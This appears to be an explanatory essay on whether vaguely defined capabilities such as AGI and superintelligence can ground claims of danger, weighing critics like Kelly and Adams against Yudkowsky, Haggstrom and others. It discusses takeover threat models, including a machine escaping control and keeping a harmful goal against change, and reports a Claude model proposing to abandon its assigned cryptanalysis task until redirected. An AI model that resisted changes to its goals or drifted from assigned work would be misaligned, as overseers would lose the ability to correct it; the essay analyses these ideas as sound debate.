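# Vague but Powerful Capabilities as Grounds for Risk Assessment

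## What makes a capability vague, and what does a risk judgement need from it?

A capability is whatever a person, group, machine or technology can reliably bring about. People often warn of danger from capabilities that they cannot define exactly, such as an enemy's "superior technology" or a machine's "superintelligence". Such phrases identify a threat category, the class of things that a warning is about, but leave it unclear which borderline cases belong to the class. Risk analysts, philosophers, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about whether a capability should be defined before anyone raises an alarm about it. Those who oppose waiting think that people may get hurt in the meantime.

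Suppose the people of a coastal town hear that strangers with superior technology have landed nearby, and that the next town along the shore fought them and lost. Nobody can say whether "superior technology" means the strangers' guns, their ships, their steel swords, or even their trained war horses. The townspeople still have good reason to post lookouts and hide the grain, because the other town lost, whatever the strangers used to win. Something similar happened in Mexico after 1519. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020) recounts how Hernán Cortés took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled the capital through him, with so few soldiers that a Spanish force sent to arrest him was twice as large. There is still dispute over how much of the outcome was due to technology rather than disease and local allies. The case shows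 only that such a worry can be sound, since plenty of strangers come ashore and trade.

### What goes into a risk assessment

Risk analysts have never agreed on what "risk" means. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled that the Society for Risk Analysis, when it was new, appointed a committee to define the word. After four years the committee gave up and advised each author to choose a definition and explain it clearly. A later committee of the society (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) wrote the *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary*, which describes a single unified set of definitions as unrealistic and lists seven definitions of risk. Meanwhile, analysts went on assessing reactors, investments and agricultural pests. This is some evidence that people can work carefully without an agreed definition of their central term, but it is weaker than it looks, because a careful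 analyst chooses a definition before calculating anything.

Kaplan's own choice came from an earlier paper with John Garrick. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treated a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each line of the answer is a triplet of a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and its damage $x_i$, and the risk is the whole set:

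$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

They warned against reducing this to probability times damage, which would equate a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance. One variant that Aven and colleagues list adds the background knowledge behind the other entries and a judgement of how strong that knowledge is. A full assessment therefore covers what could happen, how likely it is, how bad it would be, and what evidence supports those answers. A vague term causes a different problem in each of these four parts.

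Scenarios in a risk assessment can be defined quite loosely without harm. Kaplan and Garrick point out that every entry in the list of scenarios is really a category. In a reactor study, "pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. Replying to a critic who distrusted an American reactor study because of the accidents nobody had thought of, they propose adding a category called "other" and asking what probability the evidence supports for it. Some evidence is always available, because nothing in the category has happened yet, or it would have its own entry. Even a category as vague as "other" can therefore be included in the assessment. Kaplan and Garrick do require that categories not overlap, so that no event is counted twice. An assessor who lists "loss of control over AI" and "AI-assisted coup" separately needs a rule for where to count a coup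 that an AI system starts by itself.

Probability requires more precision because it must be assigned to an event. Kaplan and Garrick use the word for a degree of confidence, which they calibrate against a lottery. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence one has of drawing a ticket numbered 632 or lower out of a thousand. Let A be a strict reading of "superintelligence" and B a lax one, so that anything that satisfies A also satisfies B. Then $P(A) \leq P(B)$, and a forecaster who gives 10% for A and 40% for B is consistent. Two forecasters who give those figures for "superintelligence by 2040" may not disagree, since they may be using different readings. A forecast that uses the loose word can still be informative. If every acceptable reading (every reasonable way of making the word exact) lies between A and B, the forecaster's probability lies between 10% and 40%, and 10% is high enough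 to act on for some decisions.

To describe the consequences, an assessor needs to know what the threat would do, and much less often how it works. She also needs an account of what is at stake, which no definition of the threat can supply. Kaplan advised analysts to begin by writing a very clear description of the "as planned" scenario, in which nothing goes wrong. The townspeople can do this well because they know what it means for their town to be standing next spring, even if they cannot define what threatens it.

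A shifting definition does the most harm when people weigh evidence, because the definition determines which observations bear on the claim. If "superior technology" means guns, the townspeople can learn a great deal from a captured gun. If it also means seamanship, discipline and whatever else turns out to matter, almost any news will seem to confirm the warning and hardly any could count against it.

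### Four faults that share a name

People who call a capability "too vague" may mean different things, and conservation biology has a useful way of sorting them. *A taxonomy and treatment of uncertainty for ecology and conservation biology* (Regan, Colyvan and Burgman, 2002) separates uncertainty about facts from uncertainty in language. More data can reduce uncertainty about facts, but even a survey of every living animal would not settle where "endangered" begins. *Risk, assumptions and uncertainty* (Burgman, 2014) gives one-line descriptions of the kinds of linguistic uncertainty, including borderline cases, multiple meanings and unwanted generality. Capability terms have all of these problems, and they also cover many dimensions at once.

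In the strict sense, a word is vague if it has borderline cases that no further fact would settle. An army of forty thousand soldiers is large and one of forty is not, but for some sizes in between, even an exact count would not settle the question. A warning that uses a vague word is usually still useful, since nobody facing forty thousand soldiers needs to know the cut-off. Vagueness becomes a problem when someone has to act on the middle cases, such as an official who must apply a rule to everyone above a line.

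The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has several meanings. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) recounts that it first meant a computer that could do any task a human can, including making coffee or fixing a car. Most of the field later narrowed it to tasks that a person does at a computer, and then to most of the economically valuable ones. People who disagree about whether AGI has been achieved may therefore be using different definitions.

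A term with several meanings can also make an argument invalid. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* examines the claim that advanced AI systems will be "goal-directed" and therefore dangerous. Economic pressure may well favour systems that are goal-directed in some sense, but it is unclear whether this is the same goal-directedness that implies a zealous drive to control the universe. *Counterarguments* calls the concept vague, though the danger here is equivocation rather than borderline cases. If the argument uses "goal-directed" in two different senses, its conclusion does not follow.

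It is sometimes possible to calculate how much an ambiguity affects a forecast. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) uses Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles at regular intervals, to estimate when computers will be as fast as a human brain. Bostrom admitted that it was unclear exactly what the law states, because the doubling time had varied between one year and two and the original claim concerned the density of transistors, not the speed of chips. With his low estimate of the brain's computing power, the date is 2004 if power doubles every twelve months and 2008 if it doubles every eighteen. With his high estimate, it is 2015 or 2024. The difference in doubling time shifts the date by four years or nine, but someone who only wanted to know whether it would happen before 2030 could have ignored it.

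A capability can be vague because it has **many dimensions with no agreed weighting**. If one army has better ships and another has better archers, two people may know every fact about the ships and the bows and still disagree about whose technology is superior, because they weight the two differently. They don't need to agree on weights if one army is better on every dimension, since it then comes out ahead under any positive weights. Much of what people call "superior technology" may be a lead of this kind, so broad that nobody bothers to weigh its parts.

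A claim about a capability can be vague because it gives too little detail. "The strangers are dangerous" leaves out whom they endanger, how soon and by what means. This can be easy to fix, because the speaker may know the details and can be asked. Missing context causes a similar problem. Bostrom reports that in December 1997 the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 trillion operations a second. An ordinary games console is now faster, so a reader learns little from "powerful computer" without a date.

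### Defining a capability by its nature, by a test or by its effects

People can define the same capability in very different ways, as they can a poison. A chemist defines a poison by its nature and gives the molecule. A toxicologist may define it by a test, such as the dose that kills half of a group of rats. A cook who has watched two guests die defines it by its effects, as the thing in a particular jar that kills people. The cook understands the poison least of the three, but still knows enough to throw away the jar.

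A definition that says what a thing is by nature suits people who have to build it or search for it, but somebody has to understand the thing first. An operational definition needs less understanding, because it names a test or measurement that decides whether the word applies. Psychologists have long relied on operational definitions of intelligence. The speaker in the University of Salzburg's *What is Intelligence?* argues that nobody can measure a construct, "only an operational definition of it". The drawback is that the test may drift away from what people cared about, so passing it may not matter. François Chollet's ARC-AGI test of 2019, for example, is meant to measure flexible reasoning by having a system complete patterns of coloured squares on a grid. The computer scientist Ben Recht told Science News that there was nothing general about it, and José Hernández-Orallo suggested that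 it might only measure how well a system recognises images.

A definition by effect describes what a capability can do to the world without specifying how. It is easy to use in a risk assessment because it already states the consequences, but this also makes it easy to abuse. The forum post *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* defines intelligence as whatever allows its holder to choose what happens, even against active opposition. By this definition, people who build something more intelligent than all of humanity give up control over it, and the post adds that "there are no extra argument steps necessary". The inference is valid, but it settles very little, because the whole dispute is now about how likely anyone is to build a machine that is intelligent in this sense. Skill at mathematics or programming does not obviously qualify, and a reader who goes from "very good at cognitive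 work" to "able to prevail over all opposition" has switched between two meanings of intelligence.

### The standard definitions of AGI and superintelligence

Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills, general wisdom and scientific creativity. He left open how it is built and whether it is conscious, so it could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. This comes closest to a definition by effect, rather than by nature or by test. But the effects are performances, and they don't imply danger without a further argument.

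Several words in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence remain vague. "Much" has borderline cases, and "general wisdom" has more than one meaning. "Smarter" has many dimensions. Requiring a lead in "practically every field" avoids most of the problem of how to weight them, but "practically" allows an unstated number of exceptions, which can matter. Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community, partly because they are not intellects and partly because they do much worse than a single brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation. That exclusion may be reasonable in a forecast about machines, but it is an odd one for assessing danger, because an opponent that can design weapons is no less worrying if it cannot hold a conversation.

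More than a hundred researchers, officials and company staff met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Their definitions of AGI and superintelligence are among the most recent. They defined AGI as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans, which they took to imply that it is highly autonomous and can do most economically valuable remote work. They defined superintelligence as AI that can do any cognitive work far beyond human level. They gave both definitions to explain their own usage and did not ask others to adopt them.

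"Most" in the definition of AGI could mean most kinds of task, most hours worked or most wages paid. "As well as humans" could mean as well as the average worker or as well as a specialist, and "highly autonomous" has borderline cases. In the Singapore definition of superintelligence, "far beyond" is vague in the same way as Bostrom's "much", while "any" is, if anything, too exact. No machine can play noughts and crosses far beyond human level, because a careful child already plays it perfectly, so on a literal reading nothing could qualify. A sensible reader will restrict the definition to tasks with room for improvement. Even then, neither this definition nor Bostrom's implies the other. The Singapore wording is stricter in allowing no exceptions, but Bostrom's is stricter in comparing the machine with the best human brains rather than just "human level".

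Many cases are still clear. A pocket calculator is not AGI on any reasonable definition of the term, and a machine that outperformed the best specialists in every science and trade would just as clearly qualify.

### Two questions

Keith Adams, writing in April 2026 on the blog of the investor Pebblebed, objects that "intelligence" is not a technical term. He argues that nobody can use it to prove theorems, compute bounds on what a system can do, or test whether a system has it, and that "AGI" and "superintelligence" have the same problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the other side in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that a person caught in a forest fire burns whether or not they understand the chemistry. Adams wants intelligence defined by its nature or by a test, while the fire example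 identifies a thing by its effects, so each side could be right about its own kind of definition. They disagree about whether knowing a capability by its effects is enough to judge its risk when, unlike with fire, nobody has yet seen the worst of those effects.

How exact a definition must be depends on its purpose. The risk analyst Paté-Cornell (2025) contrasts qualitative assessments, which use terms such as "small" or "bigger than" some other risk, with quantitative ones, which compute probabilities and consequences. A loosely defined word can be good enough for a qualitative assessment or a precaution but useless for a quantitative assessment or an agreement. The townspeople who hide their grain need to know only that the strangers win battles. If they later sign a treaty requiring the strangers to leave their superior technology on the ships, somebody will have to decide whether horses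 count as technology.

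## Why do some hold that an undefined capability cannot support a claim of danger?

People who dismiss a warning because it rests on an undefined capability may think that the warning is meaningless, that nobody can prove anything about it, or that its key word changes meaning partway through the argument. These objections need separate answers, because a word can be meaningful and still not support proofs, and its meaning can shift during an argument even when everybody has defined it.

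### The claim has no meaning

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. "Smarter than humans" means something only if minds fall into a single order, from less to more intelligent.
2. Intelligence has many dimensions, so minds fall into no such order.
3. Therefore "smarter than humans" means nothing, and a warning about machines smarter than humans gives nobody a reason to worry.

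To support premise 2, Kelly asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a gorilla. He says no scientific evidence supports any such ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human can do, but nobody would call squirrels more intelligent than people overall.

Premise 2 may well be true, but premise 1 is too strong. Many pairs of minds can't be definitively ranked, because each is ahead on something. But a machine that was ahead of people on every ability would be smarter than people however anyone weighed the abilities, just like the army that is better on every dimension. Kelly himself predicts that machines will exceed us in many dimensions but that no single machine will do everything better than we do, and this prediction makes sense only if the comparison does. His reasoning would also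 show that no machine can be larger than a person, since size has several dimensions too, a point made in a well-known mock proof.

Kelly bases his prediction on an engineering rule that nothing can be the best at everything, so a machine that does many jobs will lose to specialists at each of them. But the machine doesn't have to beat specialist machines to beat people. A delivery van is slower than a racing car and carries less than a lorry, yet it beats a person on foot at both speed and load. General-purpose language models have also become good at many things at once since 2017, though unevenly. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, compares working with them to wading in a pond where the floor suddenly drops away. The model is helpful up to a certain point and useless beyond it, though that point is moving outwards.

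Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, makes a more cautious complaint. He points out that "general intelligence" can mean reasoning as people do, skill at designing AI, understanding human behaviour, proficiency with language or the ability to make correct predictions. He argues that we can define it only by pointing to ourselves, so we don't know whether it is a quantity that can be maximised. He suggests that a mind much smarter than ours might be crippled by despair.

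The ambiguity is real, but a person giving a warning can remove it by naming the ability that the warning depends on. For the fear that AI will rapidly improve itself, that ability is skill at designing AI, and for the fear of mass manipulation, it is understanding human behaviour. Whether either ability can rise far above the human level is a question of fact, and a better definition would do little to answer it. Cegłowski gives a good example elsewhere in the talk. A person who met a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought that nothing could go faster. They would have known what "faster" meant and still been wrong, because a motorcycle can outrun a cheetah.

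Some AI researchers have rejected the term "human-level AI" itself. Luke Muehlhauser's *What is Intelligence?* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes three who were asked when such AI would arrive. Pat Hayes, a past president of the field's main professional association, did not accept the notion as meaningful. William Uther thought the term was not well defined, and Alan Bundy thought the concept was not well formed. They had good reason to object to the question, because forecasting a date requires a definite event. That doesn't mean they should have had no opinion about danger, since a doctor can advise a patient to stay off ladders without naming the day he will become frail.

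Muehlhauser replies that useful work often comes before a definition. Mathematicians had no proper modern definition of "number" until the twentieth century, and they used the square root of minus one for some two hundred years before they understood what it meant. He adds that people have used the term "self-driving car" loosely since the 1930s. It could have meant a car that followed a buried cable, or a modified 1955 Studebaker that braked for obstacles but needed every turn programmed in advance. In 1995 a car called Navlab crossed the United States, steering itself for 98.2% of the way. By 2013 Google's cars had driven more than 500,000 miles under computer control without an accident, but they still had trouble with snow. Engineers made this progress without settling which of these was the first real self-driving car, though they did measure accident rates, speed and how long a car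 could go without help.

These examples show that people can do useful work with an undefined term, but not that such terms usually turn out well, because Muehlhauser chose ones that did. Chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released, and did much careful work before concluding that it didn't exist. The lack of an exact definition is therefore poor evidence of whether a term will turn out well. Muehlhauser adds that a term is useless if it carries no information, which is a much easier test to pass than exact definition.

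MIRI's *What is AGI?* offers four operational definitions, including a robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar American house and AI that could take over economically important jobs. Choosing a test that stays connected to the danger is harder. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1976 that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring us very close to an "ultra-intelligent" machine. His test was exact, but it did not measure progress toward such a machine. Chess programs overtook the world champion in 1997, and they could do nothing except play chess.

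The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes further than Muehlhauser and defends a claim about danger. Its comparison with a forest fire shows that something can be dangerous, even deadly, to people who cannot define it. But the comparison doesn't show that superintelligence exists or ever will. A person in a forest fire knows the fire is real because they can see the flames. People who feared witches had no exact definition of witchcraft either, and they could have used the same comparison to defend their fear. Yudkowsky and Soares rightly treat the case that the danger is real as a separate task, which they leave to later chapters of the book.

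They do offer some evidence by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Over thirty years humans won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees won none. Something about people evidently gives them great power over the world, and it is reasonable to name it before anyone understands it, but the name may get attached to the wrong cause. Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts list of counterarguments, imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Grace concludes that human power comes mostly from shared knowledge and cooperation rather than individual cleverness.

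If Grace is right, a machine as clever as one person would not gain much power from its cleverness alone. She doesn't find this very reassuring, because she guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at working together. A worried observer should then pay less attention to test scores for a single model and more to how many copies are running, what they can read and what people allow them to do.

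Warnings of danger therefore cannot all be dismissed on the grounds that the capability is undefined. That objection is valid against forecasts that give a date for an event nobody has specified, and against anyone who treats a rebuttal of the objection as evidence that the danger exists.

### Nothing can be proved about it

Keith Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, worries less about what the word means than about what anyone can do with it. He recalls first meeting the people who fear superintelligence in 2013, when he was starting at FAIR, Facebook's AI research laboratory. He has since watched their ideas lead intelligent people to extreme conclusions. His argument comes to this:

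1. Extreme measures against a technology, such as a ban on whole branches of research, require a theory of the danger at least as strict as computational complexity theory.
2. No theory of intelligence is nearly so strict.
3. Therefore fears of superintelligence cannot justify extreme measures.

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much work a problem requires, whatever method one uses. For example, a salesman may want the shortest round trip through a list of cities. There are 181,440 possible round trips through 10 cities and about $6 \times 10^{16}$ through 20. Clever methods avoid checking them all, but no known method always finds the shortest trip with work that grows only as a fixed power of the number of cities, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$.

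Deciding whether there is a round trip shorter than a given length is an "NP-complete" problem. Anyone can quickly check a proposed trip, but no known method quickly finds one in every case. A fast method for this problem would also give fast methods for the many other NP-complete problems. Adams stresses that the theory classifies problems, not solvers, so a superintelligence would face the same difficulty as everyone else. He suggests using hard problems as barriers around AI, much as cryptographers use them to keep messages secret. He admits that nobody has proved that NP-complete problems are hard. This is the open question of whether P equals NP, and nearly everyone who studies it expects the answer to be no.

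Hardly any assessment of danger has met the standard in Adams's first premise. One of the few that came close was made in 1945, when physicists preparing to test the first atomic bomb asked whether it might set the atmosphere on fire. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into magnesium and release 17.7 million electronvolts, so the physicists had to find out whether this reaction could sustain itself. They had a particular reaction to analyze, and Cegłowski recounts that they calculated a satisfactory margin of safety and could trust the result because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well.

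Most risk analysts work without a full theory of the danger they assess. A reactor analyst can use well-understood physics to predict how the fuel will behave, but has to rely on failure records and judgement to assess the chance that an operator will close the wrong valve. Governments have taken drastic measures with far less theory. In 1377 the port of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, began to isolate travellers from plague areas for a month, about five hundred years before anyone identified the bacterium that causes plague.

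But the people of Ragusa had seen the plague. Adams has a point here, even if his standard is too high. A warning can rest on experience, or sometimes on theory alone. A person who warns of superintelligence has never seen one and has no strict theory of it, so the evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as the behaviour of weaker systems.

Adams also calls p(doom), the probability that AI will bring about a catastrophe, a "type error" and not a number. But "no human being is alive in 2100" describes an event exactly, so it can have a probability, and nobody has to define intelligence to understand it. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) complain that writers on both sides of the debate use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. They propose that "existential risk" should primarily mean the risk of human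 extinction. A forecaster who follows their advice can state the consequence quite exactly even though the cause is still vague.

Adams's barriers, which rely on hard problems, would also protect less than he hopes. In July 2026 researchers reported an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method for verifying who sent a piece of data). According to Universiteit Leiden's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), an international team including Leiden researchers designed HAWK to resist future quantum computers. Its security depends on the difficulty of the Lattice Isomorphism Problem. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and the problem is to find a rotation that turns one lattice into another. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard and had passed two rounds of expert review over two years.

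Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The one researcher who supervised the work was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. The attack exploits a symmetry in the particular lattice that HAWK uses. Mathematicians had already proved that an efficient way to find such a symmetry would open the scheme to attack, but they had not settled whether anyone could find one in HAWK. For the smallest version, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million.

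Adams could fairly reply that the underlying problem is still hard. The work the attack requires still grows exponentially with key size, the larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to break, and doubling the key size would restore the intended security. The attack disproved nothing in complexity theory. But people would have relied on HAWK itself, not on the Lattice Isomorphism Problem in general, and HAWK had a weakness that its reviewers had missed. Cryptography Engineering points out that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of tools that experts already had. Doubling the key size would also remove most of HAWK's advantage over its rivals, because its appeal was its efficiency.

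Public-key cryptography in general shares HAWK's problem. It lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret, and it depends on a handful of problems that mathematicians believe, but have not proved, to be hard. Even a proof that P does not equal NP would not settle the matter, because ordinary secret-key ciphers could work while public-key encryption remained impossible. Computer scientists call this possibility Minicrypt, and no one has ruled it out. An attacker can also look for mistakes in the software instead of attacking the mathematics. Anthropic reports that the same model had earlier found such mistakes in several major cryptographic libraries, where programmers had implemented sound algorithms incorrectly.

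Two other replies concern what hardness results show. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that they mostly describe how fully general methods behave as problems grow without limit, which tells us little about the practical limits of people or machines. *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that an AI can use more resources than a person, and that a small advantage in intelligence may bring a disproportionate reward. Chess illustrates both points. Computer scientists have proved that chess on boards of unlimited size is even harder than NP-complete problems are thought to be. But people play on a board of 64 squares, where the theorem doesn't apply, and they lose to computers. A computer can win by playing better than its opponent, even if it plays imperfectly, and a limit that applies to both players doesn't show how large the difference in their ability can be.

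Hardness results rule out some of the wilder claims about AI. No machine is likely to solve every problem instantly, and Adams is right to object when people start an argument by assuming that a superintelligence has godlike powers. Grace uses the same theory in AI Impacts, noting that no physical system can work out the best action in every situation because the calculation would be intractable. A warning therefore fails if it requires a perfect planner, but most warnings require only a planner that is better than humans.

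### The word changes meaning midway

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, take more care than most critics to avoid a quarrel about definitions. They say explicitly that they are not just complaining about undefined terms, and they accept both premises of the argument they attack, provided that each is read in the right way. The argument, as they reconstruct it, is:

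1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

Premise 2 is Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", the idea that a very intelligent machine could have a pointless or terrible goal, such as turning as much of the world as possible into paperclips. It is a reply to anyone who expects a superintelligent machine to be wise and kind automatically.

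Müller and Cannon think that "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. In premise 1 it means general intelligence of the kind people have, but much more of it. In premise 2 it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given goal. If so, the argument equivocates and its conclusion does not follow. They then try to repair the argument by using the same meaning throughout.

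Suppose both premises are about general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons. A machine that far exceeded us at all kinds of thinking should be able to do the same, so Müller and Cannon doubt that it could have just any goal.

Suppose instead that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Programs such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, already have it at a superhuman level within their games, but they threaten nobody because their reasoning is limited to the board. To be dangerous, a Go program would have to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could think so broadly would never think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find no sense of "intelligence" that is both broad enough to make the machine dangerous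 and narrow enough to stop it from questioning its goals.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, and thinks it might sometimes do so, but argues that it would judge any change by the goals it already has. For example, a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might consider protecting ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is how many paperclips each would produce, so it would nearly always find that keeping its present goal is better. On this view, the machine is able to consider other goals, and reasoning well leads it to keep the one it has.

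Häggström allows one kind of exception. Suppose a more powerful machine tells a paperclip maximizer to take up nature conservation as its goal, promising it $10^{17}$ paperclips if it agrees and threatening to destroy every paperclip it finds if it refuses. The paperclip maximizer will then change its goal, because doing so leads to more paperclips.

He makes a similar point about the thoughts that Müller and Cannon say the Go program cannot have. A machine may be able to consider a statement but unable to conclude that it is true. For example, greater intelligence makes it harder to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because it isn't. If "better" means only "leads to more wins at Go", then a superintelligent Go program would understand the statement that keeping promises is better than breaking them, but reject it.

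This reply assumes that no goal is better than another in a way that would move every sufficiently intelligent mind, and Häggström admits as much. The machine would give up its paperclips if there were objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent mind could discover them, and if anyone who knew them would have to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and he concedes that one of his own arguments becomes somewhat circular when he uses it to rule the combination out. His answer is to treat it as one more uncertainty. If $q$ is the probability that the Tall Order is true, and $r$ is the risk of an existential catastrophe if it is false, then the overall risk is at least

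$$(1-q)\,r.$$

If $q = 0.4$ and $r = 0.1$, for example, the risk is at least 6%. It could be higher, because objective morality, if it exists, might not favour human survival.

Häggström has the stronger argument, partly for reasons he doesn't give. Premise 2 is much stronger than the argument needs. Even if some goals are impossible for a highly intelligent mind because they would not survive reflection, there would still be a danger if a machine intelligent enough to escape control could have just one goal that was bad for people. To rule that out, Müller and Cannon would have to show that reflection makes powerful minds safe, and human history offers little support for that. Cortés, for example, could reflect on his goals as well as most people can, and he still took the Aztec emperor hostage.

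But Häggström defends a rather weak conclusion. He treats any probability above zero that something will go wrong as a risk, and nearly everything is a risk in that sense. He says his own estimate for the next hundred years is about 10%, but he bases it on reasons he gives in a book, not on the two premises. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* identifies a related error in how people use the thesis. Bostrom's original arguments show that a highly intelligent machine could in theory have hostile goals. People then write as if those arguments had shown that such goals were likely, which makes the danger look greater than they warrant. No definition of intelligence would prevent this shift from "can" to "probably will".

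Grace's doubt about the word "goal-directed" also concerns a change of meaning. She starts from the one exact sense of the word, in which a system always does whatever maximises some fixed measure of value. Such a system would seek control over almost everything, since almost anything could be useful to it. But a system can push towards a result without seizing every opportunity to bring it about. She calls such systems "pseudo-agents" and imagines one built from a huge number of simple reflexes, each a rule for how to move in a particular situation. It might tidy a house very reliably, but it would never look for strange new ways to do so, and nothing would push it to become more single-minded.

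Companies want AI that gets things done, but Grace, writing for AI Impacts, doubts that they want maximisers, which pursue a goal without restraint. If the goal is slightly wrong, such a system is a bad product. The kind of goal-directedness companies pay for may therefore not be dangerous. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but that she cannot see how anyone would think it overwhelmingly likely.

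Since she wrote that in 2022, companies have built systems that pursue an assigned goal for days at a time, but those systems are not obviously maximisers. For example, in work that Anthropic published with the HAWK attack, a researcher set Claude Mythos Preview to improve the best attacks on a weakened version of AES, the standard cipher that protects much of the world's data. The model worked almost entirely by itself and succeeded after several days. But in its early runs it concluded that there was nothing easy to find, and it later proposed moving to a different cipher, so the researcher had to tell it to stick to the task. This behaviour is goal-directed in the sense that makes a system useful, but a system with a zealous drive to reach its goal would not have needed the encouragement.

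In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Ben Garfinkel (2018) raised the broader worry that most arguments for catastrophic AI accidents relied on "fuzzy, abstract concepts" such as optimisation power, general intelligence and goals, and on toy examples such as the paperclip machine. He accepted that these arguments were some evidence, but thought it unclear how much. In the toy examples, a machine also becomes highly capable before it receives its goal, whereas engineers usually give a system its goal or feedback at the start and make it more capable over time. Garfinkel still considered AI safety and governance far more promising than most other work, partly because he thought that fewer than a hundred people were working on them with the very long term in mind. He also thought that checking the arguments might be some of the most valuable work to do.

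## What does the mock proof that machines cannot be larger than people show?

Ben Garfinkel criticised the arguments for catastrophic AI accidents in 2018, but a year earlier he had made fun of the arguments on the other side. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), dated 1 April, offers seven proofs that no machine will ever be larger than a person. Each proof is a familiar objection to the idea of machines more intelligent than people, with size in place of intelligence. Buses are larger than people, so the conclusion is false and each proof must contain a mistake.

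An argument "proves too much" when its reasoning would also establish something plainly false. Gwern Branwen had a language model write a sequel to the mock proof, *On the Impossibility of Superintelligent Rubik's Cube Solvers* (2024), and told the model that the original satirised arguments that mostly either prove too much or show a bias towards human beings. Such an argument may still have a true conclusion, but anyone who relies on it has to name a premise that is true of intelligence and false of size. Size is a better comparison than solving Rubik's cubes because size has several measures, while cube solvers can be ranked by speed with a stopwatch.

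### No agreed measure of size

One of the proofs is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless. It could refer to a person's height, volume or weight, or to something more complicated, such as the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. There are infinitely many such measures, and people who predict supersized machines have no particular one in mind. Garfinkel and colleagues conclude that any future machine will be larger than people by some measures and smaller by others, and that the prediction is "not even wrong". Some AI researchers have seriously made much the same argument about "human-level AI", and Kelly made it about "smarter than humans" in his essay of the same year.

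The proof starts from the true premise that there is no single agreed measure of size, even for comparing people with one another, as a footnote to the parody points out. But a bus is larger than a person by every measure people ordinarily use, so "larger than a person" still means something. The parody therefore shows that a comparison can be meaningful without an agreed measure. Someone may still argue that machines will never be more intelligent than people, but they need a reason beyond the lack of an agreed measure of intelligence.

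In another footnote, the authors concede that some systems, such as lamp posts, already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions", but explain that the predictions they reject concern a more general kind of largeness. This copies a common response to progress in AI, that a program may beat the world champion at chess but can do nothing else. The response is often fair, and lamp posts are a hard case for the word "larger". The footnote is funny only because readers also know of machines, such as ships, that are clearly larger than people.

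Another of the mock proofs is that people already have "universal largeness". A person who wants to be taller can stand on a chair, and one who wants to be wider can put on a thick sweater. People have climbed on one another's shoulders to reach 12 metres. The supposed conclusion is that no machine could ever really be larger than a person, since no physical law limits how large people can become. The physicist David Deutsch has made the serious version of this argument. He holds that people are universal explainers, who could in principle understand anything any other mind could. In his view, a machine could be ahead only in speed and memory, and people can add both by using computers.

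Deutsch may be right about what people could understand in principle, but what they can reliably do depends on how much time they have. If a machine needs an hour to find a flaw in a bank's software and a person needs a century, the person's ability to find it eventually does little to protect the bank. Machines can also add to their own abilities, just as a crane can gain height by standing on a chair.

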